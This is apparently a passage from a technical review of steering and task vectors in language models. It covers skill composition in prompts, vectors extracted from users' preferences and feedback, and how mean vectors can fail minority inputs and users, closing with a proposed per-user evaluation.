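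Giving a model examples of the separate steps is the closest equivalent to adding step vectors. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this with 12 open models and nine combined tasks. In one task, a star before two words means "replace each with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap them", so "Rich Humble" with both symbols should become "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each step alone and of the combination.

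More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the single steps usually hurt. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each step rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two steps, and more examples of a step made them more likely to do only that one. They relied mainly on the symbols to pick out relevant examples, and they didn't reliably link two symbols together with the need for both operations.

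Writing out the intermediate result wasn't enough to fix this. Some models correctly replaced both words with their opposites but then, when they only had to swap the words, replaced them with their opposites again. Labelling the steps worked better. Liu, Xu and colleagues rewrote each single-step example as part of the full sequence, with question marks for the missing entries, to show where the example belonged. With 30 examples of each step and two of the combination, average accuracy across the 12 models was 63.6% for the original prompts, 66.7% with intermediate results and 73.4% with labelled steps.

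Their theory explains why labels can help. If each step could be any of $H$ rules and there are $T$ steps, there are $H^T$ possible combined rules. Apart from constants and a term for the allowed risk of error, the number of examples sufficient to find the right one grows with

$$T\ln H \ \text{ without step labels}, \qquad \ln H + \ln T \ \text{ with them}$$

With 100 rules and four steps, these are 18.4 and 6.0. The result shows that a suitable learner exists, but not that language models learn this way.

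A vector extracted from one of the mixed prompts could be entirely faithful and still perform only one step. Todd's sums avoid part of this problem because each vector in a sum comes from prompts that show only one task. That may be why the summed vector for capitals did so much better than the examples, although a direct comparison of the two methods would need the same tasks and model.

### Assigning the failures

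Few-shot accuracy doesn't separate the model's failures from the vector's completely. If $c$ is accuracy with the examples and $v$ is accuracy with the vector, then

$$v = c - \text{lost} + \text{gained}$$

where "lost" is the share of queries that only the examples get right and "gained" the share that only the vector gets right. GPT-J's summed past-tense vector must have lost at least 60 of every 100 queries, because accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.29. For summed capitals the gain is at least 28, but the vector could also have lost some queries. Comparing the answers query by query would show how many.

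The vector's losses are clearest where the same model succeeds with the examples. These cases include the later parts of the mixed answers, counting in Gemma 3, the scope of negation in Qwen3-4B, and past tense and French in GPT-J. GPT-J's past-tense vector is just as weak on single words, so the combination doesn't explain that loss. The rank-one limit from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* doesn't explain these losses either, since none of these tasks requires reversing a mapping. In the mixed answers, the vector comes from a token where the later parts aren't yet available in usable form. Using more vectors at the right tokens helps there, but choosing a better set of attention heads at the colon probably wouldn't.

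When a model fails even with the examples in the prompt, the failure comes from the model, as it did when both models had to give the last word of a negation's scope. The model may lack the skill, or it may not have recognised from the examples which skill to use. GPT-J's failures on capitals were mostly of the second kind, because the sum produced correct answers that ten examples had not. The improvement from labelled steps suggests that the same is true of some errors on the two-symbol tasks.

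## Vectors extracted from a user's preferences

A program can check whether a model counted correctly or chose the right antonym, but a user's preference rarely has one right answer. If someone asks a chatbot for weeknight recipes and often replies "shorter, please", many different answers to the next request would satisfy them. To score a vector extracted from such conversations, researchers either have another language model judge the resulting answers or measure how closely those answers resemble text the user wrote.

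Besides showing the preference, the conversations are all about dinner, and the user writes in a clipped style. A vector extracted from them could make the model answer briefly, talk about food or copy the user's tone, and its answer to another dinner request might look much the same in each case. The preference may also depend on context. The same user might want a long answer about a medical diagnosis, and the recipe conversations contain no evidence about whether they would.

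### In-context vectors for tone and safety

Early work of this kind dealt with tone in general, not with individual users. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used in-context vectors to make toxic sentences harmless and to change the style of a text. They added "Paraphrase:" after each sentence to prompt the model to reword it, so the vector only had to supply the direction of the change.

Brumley and colleagues left that word out in 2024, when they compared in-context vectors with function vectors in Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Function vectors did better on all four word tasks, and in-context vectors did better on the two behavioural ones:

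| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Remove toxic language | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Turn a negative review positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

The vectors with high behavioural scores also damaged the text. Given one toxic sentence, the model produced only "A:", repeated, which a toxicity classifier would classify as safe. Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from the scores, but a vector could still qualify with up to 40% of its outputs excluded. When they extracted the vectors from plain pairs of sentences, as Liu and colleagues had done, the text became more fluent and the effect somewhat weaker.

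Function vectors may have failed on tone because no small set of attention heads carries it. The 20 most important heads had little causal effect on the behavioural tasks. Placement also mattered, as adding the function vector at two middle layers improved its behavioural scores by up to 21%. The comparison also favours in-context vectors, because Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of those vectors but not of the function vectors.

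Almost everyone prefers a polite sentence to a toxic one, so these experiments can't show whether a vector carries one person's preference.

### Preferences that researchers describe by name

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 steering vectors for preferences that differ between people. The preferences come from PLUME, a benchmark in which users want emails and summaries written in particular ways. For example, one user wants summaries of film reviews to sound like an old radio broadcast and include vivid imagery.

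The vectors come from model-generated answers, not from a user's own examples. For each trait, such as a formal tone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model that would later receive the vector answered the questions under both sets of instructions, and a judge model removed answers that didn't fit. Each trait's vector is the usual mean difference between the answers with the trait and those without it.

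The study therefore tests whether a vector can carry a trait that researchers have already identified. The model doesn't have to infer the preference from what a user wrote or did.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of each vector in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but many vectors still had little effect or made the text incoherent. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. Adding the same vector at every token suits the effective traits better because they mostly affect a whole answer uniformly, while rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

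Many vectors also worked less well when the model had to write summaries or emails instead of answering general questions. Vectors for second-person narration and for headers transferred poorly in both models, while the vector for tweet style became more effective. Some of the apparent loss could come from the change in scoring, because GPT-4.1-mini scored the general answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

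PLUME's users have several preferences at once. On the general questions, where the task and judge stayed the same, combining two vectors lowered the average trait score with every method:

| Method | Trait score, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Trait score, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trait at a time | about 76 | – | about 72 | – |
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
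| Use different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

With four vectors on the summaries and emails, most methods left no sign of the preferences. Some of this loss is simple dilution. The equal-length methods add

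$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

to the hidden state, where $v_j$ is the vector for trait $j$ and $n$ is the number of traits. If the vectors are at right angles, each trait gets a push of $\alpha/n$. Subbiah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to twice the average length of a steering vector, so each trait gets about one vector length when there are two traits and half a length when there are four. This would also explain why the text became more coherent as they added traits. They suggest raising $\alpha$ with the number of traits, which would mean tuning it again for each combination.

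### Compared with a preference in the prompt

Subbiah and colleagues report no comparison with prompting, although a trait that researchers can name is easy to request in words. Other studies do compare the two, most directly Jumle's *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026). Jumle took a sentence such as "I'm vegetarian", measured how it changed the hidden states during a few follow-up requests, and added the average change to the hidden states in a later conversation without the sentence. A judge model scored each coherent answer +1 if its recommendations suited the user's preference and −1 if they went against it.

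For 15 broad leanings, the vector raised the average score by 0.20 in Qwen3.5-2B and 0.11 in Qwen3.5-9B. Putting the sentence in the prompt instead raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. By this measure, the vector kept about 28% of the prompt's effect in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. At double the strength, the original judge rated 61% and 41% of the answers incoherent. Three judges from other model families were more lenient and together found gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at that strength, still far below the prompt's.

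Jumle's explanation is that a model with the sentence in its prompt can work out what the sentence implies for each question, while the vector is a fixed average over a few questions. Averaging keeps only the part of the effect that is the same across those questions. Being vegetarian has similar consequences for most questions about food, and that vector worked well. The vectors for lactose intolerance and for having young children had no effect. The same reasoning suggests that a single vector will work poorly for a preference that depends on context, such as short recipes but long medical explanations.

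In other comparisons, prompting does worse than steering. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five randomly chosen examples of a user's past writing in the prompt of Llama 3 8B. On one dataset, this lowered the word overlap between the model's text and the user's real text from 0.44 to 0.16. Their steering method, GLASS, reached 0.49, so it was clearly more useful than the examples but can't have faithfully reproduced their effect.

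In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let 14 people control a chatbot with vectors for scales such as budget to luxury. The steered answers matched people's stated preferences better (correlation 0.44) than answers from a chatbot they could only prompt (0.11), but satisfaction did not differ significantly. GPT-4o wrote the contrasting answers used to make the vectors, and users set the strength by moving a slider, going through a calibration or giving feedback. The vectors therefore encoded the scales but not each user's position on them, which the strength setting supplied.

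Describing a user's preferences in the prompt can be a much stronger baseline than those two comparisons suggest. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated users' tastes from more than 115,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers, then described a user's tastes in the prompt. Their model of users' choices predicts that the resulting answers would win 68% of the time against answers without the description. Much of the benefit came from a single surface feature, links, which accounted for 42% of the gain over a fresh answer. A higher preference score doesn't show that a model captures everything the user wants.

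### A direction from a user's feedback

Users often reveal a preference by asking for changes without ever stating it as a rule. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, extract a vector from such requests. In each past conversation $s$, they take the hidden state for the model's first answer, $h_{s,0}$, and for its answer after feedback, $h_{s,1}$. The user's vector is the average difference over $S$ conversations:

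$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_{s,1}-h_{s,0}\right)$$

Both answers respond to the same initial request, so much of the request's topic should cancel out. Averaging across conversations should remove changes specific to one conversation. If the user keeps asking for shorter answers, the direction towards brevity should remain. The version that worked best compares the first and last answers in a conversation and averages the hidden states over each whole answer.

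Wang and colleagues created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. For each one, a language model with access to the profile held 60 four-round conversations with the assistant, which didn't see the profile. They then tested the vectors on ten new topics per user. Another language model read the profile and chose between pairs of answers, and the choices determined an Elo rating, a score originally developed for chess. In this system, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

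$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The best version raised the rating from 1364 to 1605 in Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 in Qwen3-32B. Both gains correspond to a win rate of about 80% against the model without a vector.

A separate test used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user mentions a preference and many unrelated turns follow before the question. The vector raised the share of answers that respected the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%. But the preference was still in the conversation, so the vector may have helped the model use it without encoding the preference itself.

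Two controls help show whose preferences the vectors carry. In one, Wang and colleagues reversed each user's vector. The original beat the reversed one for both models, by about 240 and 282 points in the best version. This shows that the sign matters, but a vector that carries something every user likes would also beat its reverse. For example, if all 40 users prefer concrete answers to vague ones, reversing any of their vectors would make the answers worse for everyone.

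The other control replaces the user's vector with vectors from other users, which does test whether the effect is personal. The user's own vector was better by 32 to 72 points in Qwen3-8B and by 37 to 105 in Qwen3-32B, depending on the version and strength. These leads correspond to win rates of roughly 55% to 65% and are much smaller than the gains over no vector. In Qwen3-8B, the best version gained 241 points over no vector, of which at most about 72 depended on having the right user. Other users' vectors would therefore have gained at least 169 points, or 70% of the total. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding share is at least 58%.

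These shares are rough, because the control covered only five of the 40 users and Elo points depend on which answers are compared. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from something the users' vectors have in common. That could be a widely shared preference, or the difference between a first answer and a later one in any conversation. Wang and colleagues list random vectors as another control but report no result for them.

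The smaller, personal part need not be a preference either. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in a news-classification system that compresses a user's history into eight vectors. Unlike steering vectors, these come from a trained network, but the researchers used the same kind of control. Replacing a user's history with another random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. A similar user's history lowered it by only 3.6 points, and an artificial history with the same news categories and similar text lowered it by 0.9. Category labels without any article text reproduced 86% of the difference between the user's own history and a random one.

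UPSHIFT is less exposed to this problem because Wang and colleagues drew the conversation topics at random. But the profiles could bring it back. They describe people's careers but not what kind of answers those people like, and the same profile guides both the simulated user and the judge. A simulated nurse might keep asking about health, and a judge who reads the nurse's profile might favour answers that mention it. The nurse's vector would then beat an accountant's because it carries a topic associated with nursing. Comparing it with other nurses' vectors would be a harder test.

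### Separating preference from topic

The most explicit attempt to remove topic from a user's history is by Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*. They take one of the user's past texts and measure how much the user's other texts help a language model predict each token $t$ in it:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(t \mid \text{other texts},\ \text{task}) - \log p(t \mid \text{task})$$

Tokens with a high $\Delta_t$ count as driven by preference. Another model turns them into a fluent description of the user, which existing steering methods use alongside or instead of the raw history.

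$\Delta_t$ measures something broader than the causal effect of the user's preferences, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret it. Suppose a user reviews horror films and likes to call good ones a "gem". The user's other reviews might raise the probability of "gem" from 0.002 to 0.01 and that of "gory" from 0.002 to 0.02. The scores are then 1.6 and 2.3, so both words pass the method's threshold of 1.0 for reviews. The comparison removes words that only this film calls for, because the task names the film in both conditions, but it keeps words like "gory" that reflect a topic running through the user's whole history.

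The results can't settle the matter, because the measures reward overlap with the user's real text, and topic words add to the overlap. The gains are also modest. These are scores on METEOR, a measure of word overlap, for film and television reviews:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No user history | 0.191 | 0.188 |
| Two past texts in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| The same, with an ordinary style vector | 0.210 | 0.220 |
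| The same, with SteerX's style vector | 0.214 | 0.219 |

In the smaller model, the two past texts account for about 78% of the total improvement. SteerX produced a larger improvement in a method that adjusts the model's output scores directly, but that method doesn't inject a vector into the hidden states.

When a generated review resembles the user's own, it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance comes from the vector. In one sample, the task gave the model the five-star rating and a title warning about the previews. The generated text calls the film "five-star" and warns readers not to let the previews fool them. Zhao and colleagues treat its closeness to the user's own review as a success, but the model could have taken both details from the task input.

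GLASS also tries to reduce the influence of topic, by splitting the activations into many features, few of which are active at once. It combines a general vector for the user with a separate vector for each group of similar requests, which allows for some dependence on context. Both parts improved the results. But to make the vector for a group, Chen and colleagues contrast the user's examples with other people's examples on any topic, so a subject that the user often writes about could end up in the vector. A judge rated the personalisation at only 2.0 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, though the model without it scored about 1.1.

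Pairs of texts with the same content separate style from topic more cleanly. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, had a model rewrite an author's text several times, each time reversing one aspect of the style, such as tone or structure, while keeping the meaning, so the difference between the original and a rewrite should contain little of the topic. They found that the directions for different aspects share a large common part but otherwise conflict, so a plain average loses some of the style.

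The remaining information reflects how the user writes, which is not necessarily what the user wants to read. Wang and colleagues point out that a terse request does not imply a preference for a terse answer. A vector could perfectly encode the recipe user's clipped style without encoding the same person's preference for detailed medical advice.

### A dislike recalled as a like

In one of Jumle's experiments, the vector clearly kept the topic and lost the preference. The user says "I can't stand jazz music", and the vector is the difference between the hidden states with that sentence and those with a reference. Jumle compared three references: no sentence, the opposite sentence ("I'm a huge jazz fan"), and an average over similar sentences about other kinds of music.

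A simple model shows why the choice matters. Let $t$ be the part of the hidden state that stands for jazz, $\bar t$ the average part for the other kinds of music, and $a$ the part that stands for liking something. The three differences are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no sentence:}\quad & (t-a)-0 = t-a\\
\text{opposite:}\quad & (t-a)-(t+a) = -2a\\
\text{alternatives:}\quad & (t-a)-(\bar t-a) = t-\bar t
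\end{aligned}$$

Only subtracting the opposite sentence removes jazz and keeps the dislike. Subtracting the alternatives removes the dislike, because they all express it too. Without a reference sentence, both parts stay, and the model recommends jazz if $t$ has more influence than $a$.

The results follow this pattern. Answers moved away from the disliked thing by 0.23 in the smaller model and 0.25 in the larger one, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the reference was the opposite. They moved towards it by 0.38 and 0.37 when the reference was the alternatives, and by 0.25 and 0.31 when it was no sentence. Asked what to play while cooking, the larger model recommended Miles Davis and Chet Baker to the user who can't stand jazz. The experiment covered only seven or eight dislikes, but the effect had the same direction for every judge that passed a basic check.

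Such a vector might easily pass a test with other users' vectors, because it is stable and specific to the user and brings up a subject that matters to them. It would even produce the right recommendations for someone who loves jazz. The error appears only when the topic and the preference call for different answers.

By that standard, the best evidence for an intended preference comes from Jumle's vectors with the opposite as reference. They moved answers in the right direction for dislikes and several broad leanings, though the effect was weak and the models were small. But a person wrote each opposite sentence by hand, which requires already knowing the user's preference. The vectors in the July 2026 study also start from a trait that someone has named. Neither result shows that extraction can find the preference in a user's ordinary behaviour.

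UPSHIFT and SteerX do start from such behaviour, but their tests can't separate a preference from a profession or a favourite subject. *FleetPilot* (2026), which also steers with directions from a user's history, similarly notes that its linear approximation doesn't show that a contrast isolates the user's preference.

A more decisive experiment would use pairs of simulated users with the same profession and topics but opposite preferences, such as one who wants brief answers and one who wants detailed answers. Researchers would extract a vector from each user's feedback, swap the vectors within each pair and test them on new topics. For comparison, they would also run the model with the original conversations in the prompt. If those conversations make the model brief about recipes but not about medicine, a faithful vector should have the same effect.

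## Averages over inputs and people who disagree

A vector extracted from one user's conversations averages over that user's requests. Researchers often average over much more, such as hundreds of questions or many people's choices, and some of these may require a different change in the model than the rest.

Suppose that 100 examples each give a difference between two hidden states, $d_i$, and that every difference has length 1. In 80 examples it points in a direction $a$, and in the other 20 it points the opposite way. The mean is

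$$v = 0.8\,a + 0.2\,(-a) = 0.6\,a$$

This vector is shorter than the majority's direction but points the same way. The product $v \cdot d_i$ roughly measures how far injection pushes an input towards the change it needs. It is 0.6 for the majority inputs and −0.6 for the minority inputs, so the average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The average score improves even though the vector makes every minority input worse.

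If the 20 examples instead point in a direction $b$ at right angles to $a$, the mean is $0.8a + 0.2b$. Its length is $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.82$, and its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the majority direction and 0.24 with the minority one.

| Minority direction | Push on the majority | Push on the minority | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At right angles | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
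| Opposite | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.36 |

The average is positive in all three rows for a general reason:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v\cdot d_i = v\cdot v = \lVert v\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A mean vector's average push on the examples used to compute it can't be negative, even if it pushes many of them the wrong way.

Multiplying $v$ by five gives the right-angled minority a full push of 1, but it also gives the majority a push of 4, which may damage the text. For the opposite minority, more strength only makes the error larger. Once rescaled, $0.6a$ is also identical to a vector from 100 examples that all agree, so you can't tell from its direction that a fifth of the examples disagreed.

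This arithmetic assumes that the model's response is proportional to $v \cdot d_i$, which may not hold once later layers process the vector. It also applies only to averages over separate prompts or pairs of texts. Within a single prompt, attention can give a minority example more or less weight than it would have in a simple average.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

The evidence comes from steering vectors, which are relatives of the vectors extracted from few-shot prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. They built a mean-difference vector for the trait that each set tests. For every question they measured

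$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

which is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven strengths and fitted a line. If the line slopes downwards, the input is anti-steerable, because more of the vector means less of the trait. In many of the datasets where steering had little effect overall, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

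Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for 36 such datasets with seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven types raised $m$ on average, but 29% to 43% of the samples, depending on the type, moved in the opposite direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Some of the prompts contained five demonstrations, which makes the vectors from those prompts more like task vectors. Braun and colleagues expect their results to hold for function vectors too but didn't test this.

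A high share of anti-steerable inputs isn't enough to show that a minority needs the opposite change. A vector unrelated to the trait would move about half the inputs the wrong way by chance, so if a dataset's share is near 50%, its vector may carry very little of the trait. Braun and colleagues also count every negative shift, however small. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence of distinct groups. They found that the inputs in some datasets form two clusters, sometimes with one on the negative side.

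Even then, the clusters may have nothing to do with the trait. Tan and colleagues found that many vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No", although they had balanced both in the data. Suppose a vector adds 0.3 to the answer that shows the trait and 0.5 to whichever answer is labelled B. Then $m$ rises by 0.8 when the desired answer is B and falls by 0.2 when it is A. Half of the inputs are anti-steerable and the average still rises by 0.3, without any disagreement about the trait. In some datasets these biases explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

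The choice of layer could also cause some failures. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for every dataset, as did Braun and colleagues. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer differs between traits, and it argues that a useful single vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. However, its measure of success is itself an average over questions, so a vector that scores well could still fail on a minority of them.

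*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) describes about a quarter of its prompts as resistant to injections of ordinary strength. An injection strength of 8 almost always moved the answer scores, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic. If the scores moved in the intended direction, the resistant prompts are more like the right-angled minority than the opposite one.

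### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun and colleagues found that a vector has a larger effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs when the individual differences point in a similar direction to their mean. Braun's June 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, develops such geometric predictors and concludes that a single direction is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour.

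The average cosine with the mean can't show whether a minority of inputs points the opposite way, though. In the example where 20 of the 100 differences are opposite, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The average is also 0.6 for a set of 100 differences that each have a cosine of 0.6 with their mean and otherwise scatter in all directions, but that mean pushes every input the right way. Telling the two cases apart requires the distribution of the individual cosines.

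Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested predictors of this kind on six newer models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where the denominator is the total variance of the hidden states within the two sets of answers. It had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked, and agreement with the mean did almost as well. But the outcome was each dataset's average response, and a minority that needs a different change enters the formula only as extra noise. The same limit applies to their artificial data, where the ratio closely tracked how well the mean recovered the true direction. Those data had a single true direction by construction.

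### Several directions behind one mean

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, looked for distinct groups in LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They used four tasks: judging how objects are placed relative to each other, counting them, comparing distances and comparing depths. Within each task they sorted the examples into five clusters by the hidden state just before the answer. The direction for an example is the difference between the hidden states for a correct and an incorrect answer. Each row below gives the cosine similarity between the task's mean direction and the directions of its five clusters:

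| Task | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Count | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Distance | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Depth | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Relation and Count each have one cluster that the mean hardly represents. Distance and Depth have no majority direction. Five equally large clusters at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with their mean, which is close to the values for these two tasks. The conflict between clusters may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Chen, Cai and colleagues compared one representative example from each cluster, and single examples vary more than cluster averages.

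MAST matches each question to the three most similar clusters and combines their directions. Average accuracy was 50.9% without steering, 49.7% with an ordinary mean vector and 68.0% with MAST. The gains don't closely follow how much a task's clusters conflict. Relation gained 19.4 points and Distance 16.3, even though the mean fits Relation better. Accuracy for a whole task also can't show whether the odd cluster in Relation or Count improved.

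In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar groups in text tasks. They clustered the activations of individual attention heads, kept a direction for every cluster, however small, and then chose one to suit each input. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Averaged over six models, it rose by 34% with the better version of their method and by 16% with a single mean direction in the same kind of heads.

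Their explanation is that truthful answers come in several kinds, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single mean can make the model refuse. The figures for Llama 2 7B don't quite fit this explanation, because with the single mean, refusals fell from 37% to 31% even though uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45%.

A mean vector can also fit some inputs badly when the inputs don't fall into groups. If hidden states lie along a quarter of a circle, and moving anticlockwise strengthens a trait, the right direction is north at one end and west at the other. The mean of those two directions points north-west and has a cosine of only 0.71 with each, so it fits inputs at the ends of the arc poorly even though all the inputs need more of the same trait. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, found evidence of such curvature in the activations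 for several traits, and in two small models, steering along curved paths often worked better than steering in a straight line.

### Averaging only the examples that agree

A researcher can also drop the examples that disagree instead of keeping several directions. Robertson and colleagues tried this with different wordings of an instruction. For each trait, they wrote five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to avoid it, and combined every pair with 100 questions. They found the largest subset of pairs whose average directions all had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with each other, and averaged only those directions.

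Of the 100 examples, this rule would keep the 80 in the majority and discard the other 20. If the minority points the opposite way, the vector grows from $0.6a$ to $a$, which raises the average push from 0.36 to 0.60 but worsens the push on the minority from −0.6 to −1. If the minority points at right angles to the majority, the average push rises from 0.68 to 0.80 and the push on the minority falls from 0.2 to zero.

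The higher averages come entirely from the vector's greater length, which the experimenter could also get by raising the injection strength. At equal length, dropping a minority that points opposite to the majority changes nothing. Dropping a minority at right angles to the majority raises the majority's push from 0.97 to 1 but lowers the minority's from 0.24 to 0, so the average falls from 0.82 to 0.80. In this simple picture, a stronger injection would give every benefit the rule does. The rule can help only if the discarded examples contain errors or damage the text in some other way.

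Robertson and colleagues found both outcomes. For a trait they call "hallucinating", the rule improved the score by 3.2 points out of 100 in Gemma 2 2B, where the discarded wordings had made the text incoherent at high strengths. For the same trait in Gemma 3 27B, the rule lowered the score by 1.3 points in matched comparisons, and they suspect that it removed useful variety. They recommend a small trial before using the rule. Trial results supported using it in only 6 of 60 combinations of model and trait.

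Their rule is fairly safe for unusual inputs because it discards wordings and keeps all 100 questions under the wordings that remain. But wording accounted for only 16% of the variation in direction, while the question accounted for 42% and the particular combination of wording and question for another 42%. Using the same rule to reduce the variation between questions would discard kinds of input. If the examples came from different people, the rule would discard examples from people who disagree with the majority.

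### People with a minority preference

An input is anti-steerable when the vector moves the model away from an agreed target. A person with a minority preference is a different problem, because the vector may do exactly what its makers intended and still not give that person what they want. Suppose that 80 of 100 users want shorter answers and 20 want longer ones, and that a vector extracted from all of them shortens the answer to every question. None of the inputs is anti-steerable, yet the vector makes the answers worse for the 20 users who want longer ones. Checking each question separately wouldn't reveal this, because the scoring treats "shorter" as correct. The researcher would have to score the answers separately for each person.

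No published study appears to have measured how averaging over people who disagree affects extracted vectors. UPSHIFT, which learns from a user's feedback, gives each user a separate vector instead of pooling people. Wang and colleagues report its main ratings as averages over 40 simulated users, so these ratings don't show whether users with unusual preferences benefited less.

The closest evidence comes from recommender systems. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) describes SPREE, a method that steers recommendations towards or away from popular items, with the direction and strength estimated for each user. A simpler version uses the same vector but steers everyone away from popular items by the same amount. The per-user version consistently matched individual tastes better. It left the overall popularity of the recommendations roughly unchanged because increases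 for some users offset decreases for others, so that average alone would not have shown the improvement.

In the 80/20 example, this means using $a$ for the majority and $-a$ for the minority. One vector can therefore serve two opposed groups if the system knows which group each user belongs to. Changing the sign doesn't help users whose preference is orthogonal to the vector.

A minority preference can also disappear before anyone extracts a vector. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies models adapted to the opinions of demographic groups. Its training pairs label each group's most common answer as preferred and every other option as rejected, including some that a large minority chose. A vector extracted from pairs like these could look consistent even though the group disagreed, because the labels record only the most common answer.

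### A test based on majority votes

To find out whether a vector fails people with minority preferences, researchers need a way to identify them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, offer one for data in which several users choose between the same pairs of answers. They take the majority's choice for each pair and count how often each user agrees with it:

$$m_u = \frac{\text{pairs on which user } u \text{ agrees with the majority}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

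A user whose agreement $m_u$ is below 50% is a minority user. In one dataset with eight simulated users, agreement ranged from 33% to 93%, so the user at 33% was a minority user. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them, on all the users' choices together, and it failed to capture that user's preferences. A reward model trained only on that user's choices did capture them.

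The definition fits the earlier arithmetic well, because if each choice counts as +1 or −1, the cosine similarity between a user's choices and the majority's is $2m_u - 1$. The 50% threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0, so it picks out people who lean in the opposite direction from the majority, such as the minority user at −0.34. It misses people whose preferences are nearly at right angles to the majority's. In another of the datasets, agreement ranged from 51% to 59%, which gives cosines of 0.02 to 0.18. None of those users counts as a minority, although a single pooled vector might help none of them much.

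A test of extracted vectors could use the same data:

1. Identify the minority users from half of the pairs.
2. Extract one vector from demonstrations that represent all users in equal numbers, and a separate vector from each user's own demonstrations.
3. On the other half of the pairs, measure how often the model prefers the answer that each user chose, with no vector, with the pooled vector and with the user's own vector.
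4. Repeat the measurement with the demonstrations in the prompt instead of the vectors.

The results need to be broken down by user. If agreement rises by 5 points for seven users and falls by 14 for the eighth, the average still rises by 2.6.

As with the antonym examples, the run with demonstrations in the prompt shows whether the demonstrations or the vector lost the minority preference. If the model does well for the minority user with the pooled demonstrations but not with the pooled vector, the vector lost the preference. To do well with the pooled demonstrations, the model would need something in the prompt that indicates whose preference to follow, such as a name beside each choice and beside the query.

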